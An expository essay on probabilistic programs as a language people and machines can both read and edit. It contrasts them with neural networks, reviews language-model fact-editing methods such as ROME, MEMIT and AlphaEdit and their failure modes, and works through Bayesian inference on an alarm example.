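# Probabilistic programs as a shared language between people and learned models

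## What it means for people and a model to share a language

Probabilistic programming is a way of writing knowledge about an uncertain world as computer code. A probabilistic program describes how data could have come about, including the steps that involve chance, and a general-purpose algorithm works backwards from observed data to its probable causes. Statisticians have worked in roughly this way since about 1990. Some AI researchers also want to use probabilistic programs as a shared representation, a form of knowledge that a person and a machine can both read, change and reason with. Neural networks, the dominant kind of learning machine, do not provide such a representation.

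Suppose an analyst works with a catalogue that lists the orbital periods of satellites in minutes. For some geosynchronous satellites, which orbit the Earth once a day, a clerk entered 24, the period in hours, instead of about 1,440. A neural network trained on this catalogue predicts that a certain kind of small geosynchronous satellite orbits the Earth in 24 minutes. The analyst knows this is wrong because nothing orbits the Earth in much less than an hour and a half. She wants to find and correct whatever in the model produces this prediction. She also wants the correction to fix answers that depend on the period, such as the satellite's speed, without changing unrelated answers.

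She can repair the catalogue and train the network again, if she has the catalogue and can afford the training. Opening the network and looking for the mistake will not get her far. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each unit in it multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve *f*, so that a unit with two inputs computes

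output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

where *b* is one more adjustable number. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, measures the error *E*, and nudges every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size, and the derivative ∂*E*/∂*w* measures how much the error would grow if that one weight increased slightly. The procedure repeats this update over many examples and never assigns a meaning to any weight. Each example changes many weights that other examples also depend on, so the 24-minute mistake can't be traced to a specific place in the weights. Researchers have methods for rewriting a single fact in the weights, but those methods have their own problems.

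If the catalogue's model had been a probabilistic program, one line would have calculated the period from the size of the orbit, using Kepler's third law, and another might have described how clerks record periods. The analyst could have seen that the program didn't allow for a clerk entering hours, and added that possibility.

### What a shared representation has to allow

Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993), in *What Is a Knowledge Representation?*, distinguished five roles that a representation plays, two of which bear directly on the analyst's problem. A representation is a medium for efficient computation, because a machine has to calculate with it. It is also a medium of human expression, the language in which people tell the machine and one another about the world. Davis and his colleagues held that people must be able to speak this language "without heroic effort", and that being able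 to say something in it in principle is not enough.

Reading a program and writing one are separate skills, just as many people can follow a contract they could not have drafted. MIT's *6.871* (2006), a course that took up the same five roles, distinguishes understanding what somebody has expressed from producing the right expression ourselves. The analyst needs both skills, and she also needs to foresee what her change will do. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, comes close to this last requirement. It calls for a small change in the problem to need only a small change in the representation, and for a person to be able to see easily whether the stated knowledge is correct. But a small edit can still have large and surprising consequences, so foreseeing its effect is a separate requirement. In a big spreadsheet, for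 example, each formula can be legible even though nobody can predict the total.

On the machine's side, the textbook's requirements are efficient computation and knowledge that can come from people, data and past experience. Weights meet both very well. Handwritten expert rules are easy to read but hard for machines to learn. English is easy to read and write, and machines now learn it well, but no fixed procedure determines what follows from a paragraph, or with what probability.

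The names in a shared language also have to mean what they appear to mean. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits distinguish a representation from a mere data structure by its correspondence with the world, which constrains what the symbols may do. A graph, as a data structure, may contain cycles, but if it represents family relations, its parent links may not form one, because nobody is their own ancestor. A program with a variable called `period` that actually tracks something else would look readable but mislead its readers.

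These demands conflict. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.4*, observe that a high-level description is easier for a human to specify and understand, while a low-level one can be more accurate and predict better because it includes details that may matter. A readable model may therefore be less accurate. The case for accepting some loss of accuracy rests on another point from Davis and colleagues, that every representation of the natural world omits or distorts something, so any system that reasons broadly enough with one will reach false conclusions, however sound its reasoning. If every model will be wrong somewhere, it matters a good deal whether someone who notices the error can repair it.

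### Models, evidence and Bayes' rule

A probabilistic program expresses a generative model, which describes the ways the data could have come about and assigns each a probability. For the satellite catalogue, the model might be that a satellite has an orbit, the orbit determines its period, and a clerk records the period, usually in minutes but occasionally in hours. The recorded number is data. Whether the clerk used hours is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observed and that has to be inferred.

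Inference means working out the probabilities of the latent variables once the data are in. The rule for doing so is Bayes' rule. If *X* stands for the latent variables and *Y* for the data,

*p*(*X* | *Y*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*) · *p*(*X*) / *p*(*Y*)

where the bar means "given". The term *p*(*X*) is the prior, the probability of *X* before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, *p*(*Y* | *X*), is the probability of seeing these data if *X* were true. The result on the left is the posterior, the probability of *X* with the data taken into account. In words, an explanation gains credit in proportion to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it accounts for what happened. The term underneath, *p*(*Y*), is the marginal likelihood: the probability that the whole model gives to the data, averaged over every possible value of the latent variables.

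Say the analyst thinks that clerks enter hours for 2% of geosynchronous satellites. If a clerk used hours, the entry will read 24 about nine times in ten. If the clerk used minutes, only some other slip could produce a 24, say one time in 10,000. When the entry is 24, "hours" therefore scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 and "minutes" scores 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000098. Their sum, 0.018098, is the marginal likelihood, and dividing 0.018 by it gives a posterior of 99.5% for hours. Someone who disagrees with the 2% can change it and repeat the calculation. At 0.5% the posterior is still about 98%, so both parties can see that their disagreement hardly matters in this case.

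With two explanations, computing the marginal likelihood takes one addition, but the calculation is usually much harder. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Captchas, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out bots. The ordinary neural approach is to label a large number of Captchas by hand and train a network to map image to text. A probabilistic programmer instead writes a program that draws a random string and renders it in the same distorted style, then infers which strings could have produced a given image. For one noisy image, the posterior included both "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY", as it should when a smudge might be a B or an R. The exact calculation has to sum over every possible string, and six characters from the 62 letters and digits give about 57 billion of them. Practical systems therefore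 approximate, most often by drawing a large sample of explanations in proportion to their posterior probability.

The program that renders Captchas contains no instructions for this search. A separate piece of software, the inference engine, takes any model in the language together with some data and computes or approximates the posterior. Because the two are separate, the analyst can change the model's assumptions about clerks without knowing how the sampling works, and the engine recomputes every conclusion from the new assumptions. In a neural network, the same weights hold both what the network has learned about satellites and how it turns a question into an answer, so the analyst has no separate assumptions about satellites to edit.

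The drawback is that a general probabilistic engine contains no knowledge specific to the problem it is solving. Davis and colleagues had already noticed the same difficulty with logic. An inference procedure that must work for every problem cannot be used to tell which inferences are worth making in a particular one, so the user has to guide it, because unguided search is hopeless.

### From expert systems to Pyro

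The separation comes from the expert systems of the early 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist's judgment. According to *The BUGS project* (Lunn, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009), their builders agreed on keeping a knowledge base of local, declarative statements apart from the engine that applied them. MYCIN, a medical system, held rules that linked symptoms to diseases, and a physician could read them. The builders could not agree on how to handle uncertainty. Influential systems from Stanford attached "certainty factors" to their rules and combined them by somewhat arbitrary principles, which one prominent statistician dismissed as "ad hoc quantitative mumbo-jumbo". This complaint about rigour also matters for editing, because if a number attached to a rule has no definite meaning, a reader cannot say what should happen when someone raises it from 0.6 to 0.7.

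Bayesian networks gave the numbers a meaning. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each quantity is a point and arrows run to it from the quantities it directly depends on, its parents. The arrows never form a loop. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of local terms,

*p*(*V*) = ∏ *p*(*v* | parents of *v*)

with one factor for each quantity *v*. An expert can state one relation at a time, and the mathematics joins the pieces. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, worked through a real medical example of moderate complexity. People supplied the structure of the network and their own subjective probabilities, and as cases accumulated, statistical methods revised those probabilities from the data. That is already a small shared representation, with a person writing the first draft of the numbers and a machine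 correcting it.

BUGS turned the diagrams into a language. The name stands for Bayesian inference using Gibbs sampling, a method that guesses a value for every unknown and then redraws them one at a time, each given the current values of its neighbours in the network. Work began in 1989 at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge, and by 2009 the Windows version had more than 30,000 registered users, in fields from disease mapping to fisheries. A user wrote down how each quantity depended on its parents, and BUGS carried out the inference. The language was deliberately narrow. Statements could come in any order, which made them easier for the software to interpret, but it had no if–then–else, which Lunn and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

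Church, a language named after the logician Alonzo Church, appeared in 2008. In *Church*, a reposting of the original paper, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues (2012) complained that researchers still wrote the inference code for each new model by hand. They built their language on Lisp, a general programming language, so that a model could be any program that makes random choices and is sure to finish. A single command, `query`, runs such a program under the condition that some statement about its outcome holds. In their introductory example, the program infers whether it rained, given that the grass is wet and that a sprinkler might also have wetted it. A person can type in the probabilities of rain and of the sprinkler being on, or change one definition so that the program learns them from records of other days. The same program can therefore hold knowledge from a person or from data.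 Church programs can also take other Church programs as data, which the designers saw as a way for a machine to learn programs as well as numbers. They acknowledged that `query` was not yet efficient enough for typical machine-learning work.

Much of the later work aimed to make probabilistic programming faster and more widely usable. In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advanced Machine Learning, which aimed to shorten model code and reduce the expertise needed to build a model. Stan kept the BUGS style of modelling but sampled faster, and PyMC brought probabilistic programming to users of Python, a general-purpose language. Pyro runs on PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, so a Pyro program can include neural networks.

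Most users of these tools are statisticians who want an answer from their data. The idea of a common language for people and machines comes from a smaller group. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the designers of Church, has described the goal as probabilistic languages that are "read and written by both humans and machines". His group at MIT tried a system of this kind on a real catalogue of satellites. A query for the geosynchronous satellites with the least probable orbital periods returned one whose period had been entered as 24 minutes instead of the intended 24 hours.

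Large language models have since made the writing half of that goal seem more achievable. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) argues that a good machine "thought partner" needs a model of the world and of the person it works with, and proposes building such partners by combining language models with probabilistic programs and other explicit structures. ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026) describes source code written partly by engineers and partly by machines, which learn some of it from data and synthesize some from natural language. It makes a bolder claim than most about the advantage over neural networks, saying that probabilistic programs "can report what they know, what they don't, and why", and that people can design them in modules, debug them and test them. The supporting results it cites concern performance, running time, power use and code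 about 20 times shorter than experts' handwritten versions. Short code can be very hard to read, and none of these results measure whether people who read the programs understand them.

The proposal therefore depends on two claims. The first is that people can inspect and edit such programs. This claim fails if readers misjudge what a program implies, if an edit that looks local unexpectedly changes conclusions elsewhere, or if useful programs are too long for anyone to follow. The second is that the programs can stay readable when they include neural networks, which they need for images, sound and free text, and often for fast inference. This claim fails if the values that the networks assign to named quantities represent something other than what the names suggest.

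## Why people cannot edit a neural network through its weights

The analyst with the 24-minute satellite can print out every weight in her network, but the printout will not help her edit it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) pointed out that researchers have a complete description of a trained network and can compute any intermediate value in it, yet cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. Lillicrap and Kording attributed this to the network's size. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, but a network that sorts photographs into everyday categories did not readily compress below about 100,000 weights, and the compressed versions were no easier to read.

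Size cannot fully explain why people cannot edit a network through its weights. A probabilistic program that covered as many details of the world would also be long. But the program would have a particular line that deals with the satellite's period, while a network has no such place, and a layer with only two weights is enough to show why.

### Two facts in two weights

A question reaches this small layer as a pair of numbers, called its key. The layer multiplies the key by its weights and adds up:

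answer = *w*₁*k*₁ + *w*₂*k*₂

Suppose the key for a question about satellite A is (1, 0), the key for a question about satellite B is (0.6, 0.8), and the weights are 2 and 1. The answer for A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, and the answer for B is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The fact about B is spread over both weights, and the first weight is used for both facts, so neither weight represents a fact on its own.

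The right answer for A turns out to be 3. The smallest change that produces this answer, measured by the sum of the squared changes to the weights, adds 1 to the first weight and leaves the second alone. This raises A's answer by 1, as intended, but it also raises B's answer by 0.6, which is the overlap between the two keys (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8).

An editor can avoid this damage by raising the first weight by 1 and lowering the second by 0.75, which gives 3 for A and leaves B at 2. But if the layer also stores a third fact, under the key (0, 1), that answer falls by 0.75. With two weights, an editor can set only two answers independently, and those two determine all the others. The keys in real layers contain thousands of numbers, but real layers also store far more facts, and nothing in training prevents their keys from overlapping. Some overlap is useful. If geosynchronous satellites have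 similar keys, what the network learns about one carries over to the others, but an edit to one also changes the answers for the others.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, looked for this effect in large language models, networks trained to predict text. They took 1,000 pairs of facts and, for each pair, measured the overlap between the lists of numbers that represented its two facts in an intermediate layer, using a measure that equals 0.6 for the two toy keys. They then edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's output on the other shifted. Overlap predicted the shift well, with rank correlations from 0.70 to 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. However, they chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be with random pairs. The two facts need not be related in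 meaning. In one illustration, an edit to a political fact changes an answer about music.

### How to change one fact

The best-known method for rewriting a fact is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit replaces the object, say with "Paris".

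Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model recalls such facts. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so the model usually no longer gives the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state helped the model recall the fact. They tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect depended on the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, which process each position in the text separately.

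ROME treats one weight matrix *W* in such a layer as a large version of the toy case. A key *k* goes in and a value *v* = *Wk* comes out, but the value is now a long list of numbers. The edit has three steps.

1. Find the key. The editor feeds the model short texts that end in "the Space Needle", each with a different random opening, and averages the lists of numbers that arrive at *W*.
2. Find the value. A search looks for an output *v* that makes the model continue with "Paris". A penalty discourages values that alter the model's general description of the subject. No weight has changed yet.
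3. Change the weights so that *k* produces *v*, while disturbing the other stored keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact formula:

*W*new = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The factor (*v* − *Wk*) is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ summarises a large sample of keys *K* from Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many of those keys share. The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name.

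In the toy layer, with *C* built from the keys of A and B, the formula gives (1, −0.75), the same careful edit as before. If *C* also includes the third key, the edit has to be a compromise. A's answer still rises by 1, but B's rises by 0.37 and the third falls by 0.29.

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false edits. On 7,500 of them, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new object a higher probability than the old one after a ROME edit, and did so in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For neighbouring subjects, where the old object is still true, the model gave the right object the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training on the new fact inserted it just as well but left only 40.4% of the neighbours right. ROME changes one fact at a time and in one direction only, so "the Space Needle is the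 landmark in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

The choice of which layer to edit has proved less principled than it first looked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between the layers that causal tracing picks out and the layers where editing works. The traced layer also depends on how the fact is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tried three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and traced the fact to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing.

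### Editing thousands of facts

MEMIT, the successor that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, built on ROME, solves for many new facts together and spreads the change over several layers. Its update for one layer is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *K*₁ holds the new keys, *R* holds the gaps between wanted and present outputs, and *C*₀ stands for the keys already in use. ROME forces its one new fact to hold exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, and a setting controls how much the old ones count. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the model gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts had barely moved, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

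Edits made one after another are harder because their small disturbances add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that models edited repeatedly first lost other facts gradually and then broke down. The gradual phase lasted much longer with MEMIT than with ROME.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule the damage out mathematically. Their method multiplies the change by a matrix *P* that removes every component lying along the protected keys *K*₀, so that

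(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

and the outputs for those keys stay exactly as they were. The toy layer shows both the appeal and the limit of this. If only B needs protection, the edit (1, −0.75) is still available. If the third fact needs protection too, no free direction remains, and *P* deletes the whole edit. In practice, Fang and colleagues estimate the protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and count a direction as free when those keys hardly use it. They then made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights:

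| | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit is clearly the best of these methods and has a proof that it preserves knowledge, yet its edits still corrupted more than a fifth of the neighbouring facts. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and holds only as far as the "free" directions really are free. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed these scores with the original code and then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also damaged the models' general abilities and their safety-related refusals, and AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models.

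### What should follow from an edit

Most of these scores check whether a model reproduces a new fact and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. The analyst also needs the satellite's speed to change along with its period. A probabilistic program that calculates one from the other makes that change automatically, but an edited network has no such calculation.

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, an early benchmark for these ripple effects. It tests whether the facts that should change with an edit do change, and whether other facts, including some about the same subject, stay the same. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new US president, which should also change who the first lady is. In its tests on Llama 3, MEMIT inserted 99.8% of the edits, but the model correctly answered only 18.6% of the questions whose answers followed logically from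 them.

Part of that gap comes from the test. A question may ask where someone is, given that the person graduated from a particular university. If the model's city for that university differs from the one in the reference database, its answer counts as wrong even when it follows from the edit. Dong and colleagues made versions of the benchmark that remove or supply such intermediate facts.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of ripple for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the related facts changed as they should. This is much higher than 18.6%, but it covers a different model and a wider set of related facts. Of the facts that should have stayed the same, 64.7% went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit did worst on this measure, at 71.2%, even though it was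 designed for preservation. Its protected keys come from a general sample of Wikipedia facts, whereas RippleEdits tests the edit's closest neighbours, where overlap is likely to be greatest.

### Edits that only look successful

An edited model may also give the new answer because the subject's name now triggers it, regardless of the rest of the sentence. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the word "not", applying nine editing methods to two models with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the model's answer for the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. On a version of CounterFact, Llama 3 edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts, and still gave it 69.4% of the time when the prompt ended in "is not". In the reverse test, after edits of the form "is not English", the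 model completed "is" with "English" in 81.5% of cases.

On one of Liu and colleagues' four datasets, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated prompts, so the paper's conclusion that the methods collapse on all four is too strong. Unedited language models also tend to mishandle "not". A second test avoids that problem by asking the model whether the edited statement is true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new object but labeled only 37.3% of the same statements true. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edits had replaced the old facts in the model.

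An edited model often still contains the original fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask, a pattern that sets some of the edited weights to zero, on 3,000 edits and then applied it to edits outside the training set. Across three models, removing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the model favor the original fact again in 68–82% of these cases. The mask can only delete weights and contained no information about these facts, so they must have survived the edit somewhere in the network. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT write an unusually strong signal, which later layers attend to at the expense of the original fact. In support of this, editing success fell from 98% to 38% when they applied the mask during the edit. If they are right, it is less surprising that edits fail to update related facts, because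 the knowledge from which the model derives those facts has not changed.

Benz and colleagues found a similar sign in a single case. When the unedited GPT-2 XL predicts Elon Musk's birthplace, "South" (the start of "South Africa") becomes the top candidate only around layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit changes the answer to "Germany", "Germany" is the top candidate as early as layer 24.

A single edit occasionally ruins the whole model. Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. Similar edits about Sri Lanka and Germany did not cause this damage. The case fits an earlier finding that the risk comes from subjects that are a single token, the unit of text a model reads, at the very start of the prompt. For such subjects, the denominator in ROME's formula can be abnormally small, which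 makes the weight change enormous.

An edit that survives all this may still be lost later, because developers often fine-tune a model, that is, train it further for a particular use. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 50 facts into GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it in four ways on data unrelated to the edits. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts from the original training. Editing cut the model's recall of these original facts from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning did little further harm. The edited facts were lost much more easily, especially those inserted with ROME and MEMIT. Routine maintenance could therefore bring back the error the analyst had corrected without anyone noticing.

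### Replies from the defenders

Some of these failures have known remedies. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as original ones if fine-tuning left the first 40 of the 48 layers unchanged. Collapse after one edit seems to be mainly a problem with ROME. In tests by Holmov and colleagues, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, while MEMIT raised it only to 17.9. In models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, edits worked for one-token answers but weakened as answers grew longer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced this problem to the editor, which had prepared the edit only for a completely blank answer. Preparing it for partly filled answers as well restored much of the performance.

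Fang and colleagues' projection is one example of better regularisation, which means extra constraints on how the weights may change. Another method, from Huang and colleagues, computes the new values for an edit and its related facts together, limits changes that would spill over onto facts that should stay the same, and rejects edits that look too risky. It improved both kinds of ripple score by at least 7%, but the error rates were so high to begin with that a good deal of damage remains.

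ChainEdit (Dong et al.) works out what follows from an edit before making it. It starts with 3,120 candidate rules extracted from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and uses a language model to select those that generally hold. One rule is that a person's mother is the spouse of that person's father. If an edit gives Alice a new father, the system queries the model for the new father's spouse and adds the answer as a second edit. With these rules, MEMIT's score on logical consequences rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, while its success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. A variant that better handles several edits to one subject scored 61.5% on logical consequences and 98.2% on the original edits.

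This is the largest gain on ripple effects in any of these studies, and it comes from human-readable rules outside the network. The weights still do not connect the two facts, so each consequence needs its own edit, and each edit may disturb something else. The rules can also be ambiguous. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule does not determine which of the two fathers is correct.

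Other methods leave the weights unchanged and supply the correction as text, either in the prompt or from an external store. This avoids interference between stored facts, but the model may misinterpret the text it retrieves, and the corrected knowledge is stored outside the weights.

Most studies of failed edits used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact failure rates may not apply to larger models. Changing one fact is difficult because many facts share the same weights. This difficulty doesn't depend on size in any obvious way, since a larger model has more weights but also stores more facts.

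### Reading a network from the inside

Editing would be safer if people could first see what the weights do. Interpretability researchers study a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the kind of overlap found in the toy layer. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning a person can name. Other researchers look for circuits, small parts of the network that together account for one behaviour.

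*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) questions how much such findings prove. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" using the standard statistics of the time. The equivalent for AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In one demonstration, a probe on a randomised language model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success. Earlier studies had found that, in random networks, sparse autoencoders produce features that look meaningful and methods for finding circuits produce explanations.

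A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so a probe can succeed even if the network has computed nothing of interest. A plausible label for a feature is therefore weak evidence, though the features found in trained networks may still be real. The proposed remedy, which takes little extra work, is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and report only results that exceed those from the copy. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and made others much smaller.

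Even after that correction, several incompatible explanations can fit a large network's behaviour equally well, because the network contains redundant pathways. An editor who finds one mechanism that produces an answer may therefore have missed others. The surviving facts that Holmov and colleagues uncovered are what we would expect in that case.

There is therefore considerable doubt that researchers can recover the one true algorithm inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the more modest standard of judging an explanation by how well it helps people predict and control what the network does. An analyst might learn from such an explanation when her network is likely to go wrong, but she would not learn which part to correct unless somebody had built the network around named concepts.

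## How a probabilistic program states knowledge and draws conclusions from it

Programmers name the concepts in a probabilistic program before the machine learns anything. Most of the program is ordinary code, such as arithmetic, functions and if-statements, but two additional instructions, `sample` and `observe`, handle uncertainty. `sample` draws a random value from a probability distribution to represent something that nobody has observed. `observe` records that a known value came from a given distribution. The teaching language that van de Meent and colleagues designed has only eight kinds of expression, and the six besides `sample` and `observe` are common in ordinary versions of Lisp.

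### An alarm with two possible causes

A machine has a fault with probability 0.02, and there is a heat wave with probability 0.10. A fault sets off the machine's alarm with probability 0.9, a heat wave does so with probability 0.3, and the alarm also goes off for no particular reason with probability 0.01. These triggers work independently of one another. The alarm is now sounding, and an engineer wants to know whether the machine has a fault. In a notation close to Python, the program is:

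```
def machine():
    fault  = sample(bernoulli(0.02))
    heat   = sample(bernoulli(0.10))
    silent = 1 - 0.01
    if fault: silent = silent * (1 - 0.9)
    if heat:  silent = silent * (1 - 0.3)
    observe(bernoulli(1 - silent), True)
    return fault
```

`bernoulli(0.02)` is a weighted coin that comes up true 2% of the time. The variable `silent` holds the probability that the alarm stays silent, which requires every trigger to fail, so the program multiplies the triggers' chances of failure. It starts with 0.99 for the spontaneous trigger, then multiplies by 0.1 if there is a fault and by 0.7 if there is a heat wave. The `observe` line records that the alarm went off, and the last line specifies the quantity the engineer wants. Goodman and colleagues combined rain and a sprinkler the same way in Church, with a function called `noisy-or`.

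Each number in this program is a separate claim that a reader can dispute, like the 2% for clerks who enter hours.

### Traces and scores

Each run of the program records the value of every `sample` in a trace. One possible trace is fault = false, heat = true. Its score is the probability of the sampled values multiplied by the probability of the observed ones given those values. With heat and no fault, the alarm goes off with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.307, so this trace scores 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.307 = 0.0301.

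An engine can compute the score of any trace by running the program in a slightly unusual way, which Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, describe. At each `sample`, the engine looks up the value recorded in the trace instead of drawing a new one, and multiplies a running total by the probability of that value. For a trace *x* and data *y*, the result is

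*p*(*x*, *y*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | earlier choices) · ∏ⱼ *p*(*y*ⱼ | earlier choices)

with one factor for each `sample` and one for each `observe`. This joint distribution over traces and data is the meaning of the program. The marginal likelihood is the sum of the scores of all possible traces, and the posterior is each trace's share of that sum:

*p*(*y*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*, *y*)

*p*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*y*)

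The alarm program has only four possible traces, so the engineer can list them all.

| Fault | Heat wave | Prior | Chance of alarm | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.00186 | 0.033 |
| yes | no | 0.018 | 0.901 | 0.01622 | 0.285 |
| no | yes | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.03009 | 0.528 |
| no | no | 0.882 | 0.010 | 0.00882 | 0.155 |

The scores add up to 0.0570, the probability that the model gives to an alarm. The two traces with a fault account for 0.0181 of this, so

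P(fault | alarm) = 0.0181 / 0.0570 = 0.317

The alarm has raised the probability of a fault from 2% to about 32%. A heat wave is still more probable, at 56%.

### Why the second cause matters

Suppose the engineer looks outside and finds a heat wave. Only the two traces with heat remain, and the probability of a fault falls to 0.00186 / (0.00186 + 0.03009) = 0.058. If the weather is cool instead, the other two traces remain, and the probability rises to 0.01622 / (0.01622 + 0.00882) = 0.648.

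The weather does not affect the machine's condition in this model, so before the alarm sounds, learning of a heat wave leaves the probability of a fault at 2%. After the alarm sounds, the same news lowers that probability from 31.7% to 5.8%, because the heat wave can account for the alarm without a fault. Statisticians call this explaining away. It also appeared in the Church program for wet grass, where rain and the sprinkler were each plausible causes but seldom occurred together.

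The connection between heat waves and faults follows from two lines that each describe one cause, though nobody wrote a rule for it. Such a rule would be awkward to write directly. "If the alarm sounds, suspect a fault with confidence 0.317" is wrong on both hot and cool days. With ten possible causes, an expert would need 1,024 such rules to cover every combination, while the program needs two numbers for each cause and one for the spontaneous trigger. A program that left out heat waves would give 0.648 after every alarm, and engineers who trusted it would often take apart healthy machines during heat waves.

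The program also runs from causes to effects, the direction in which people tend to know the probabilities. Meijer's *Making Money Using Math* describes conditioning as a way to invert a function whose output is random. Conditioning turns the alarm program from a function from causes to alarms into one from alarms to causes. The engineer can ask about the heat wave instead of the fault by changing the last line to `return heat`.

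### When there are too many traces to list

A program with 50 yes-or-no choices has about a million billion traces, and a program with one continuous quantity has infinitely many. Algebra can sometimes still give an exact answer. *Exact Bayesian Inference on Discrete Models via Probability Generating Functions* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2023) presents Genfer, a tool that gives exact answers for a large class of programs with discrete data, including some in which a count has no upper limit. Genfer performed competitively with sampling methods on real problems that three earlier exact tools could not handle. Most programs outside such classes need an approximation.

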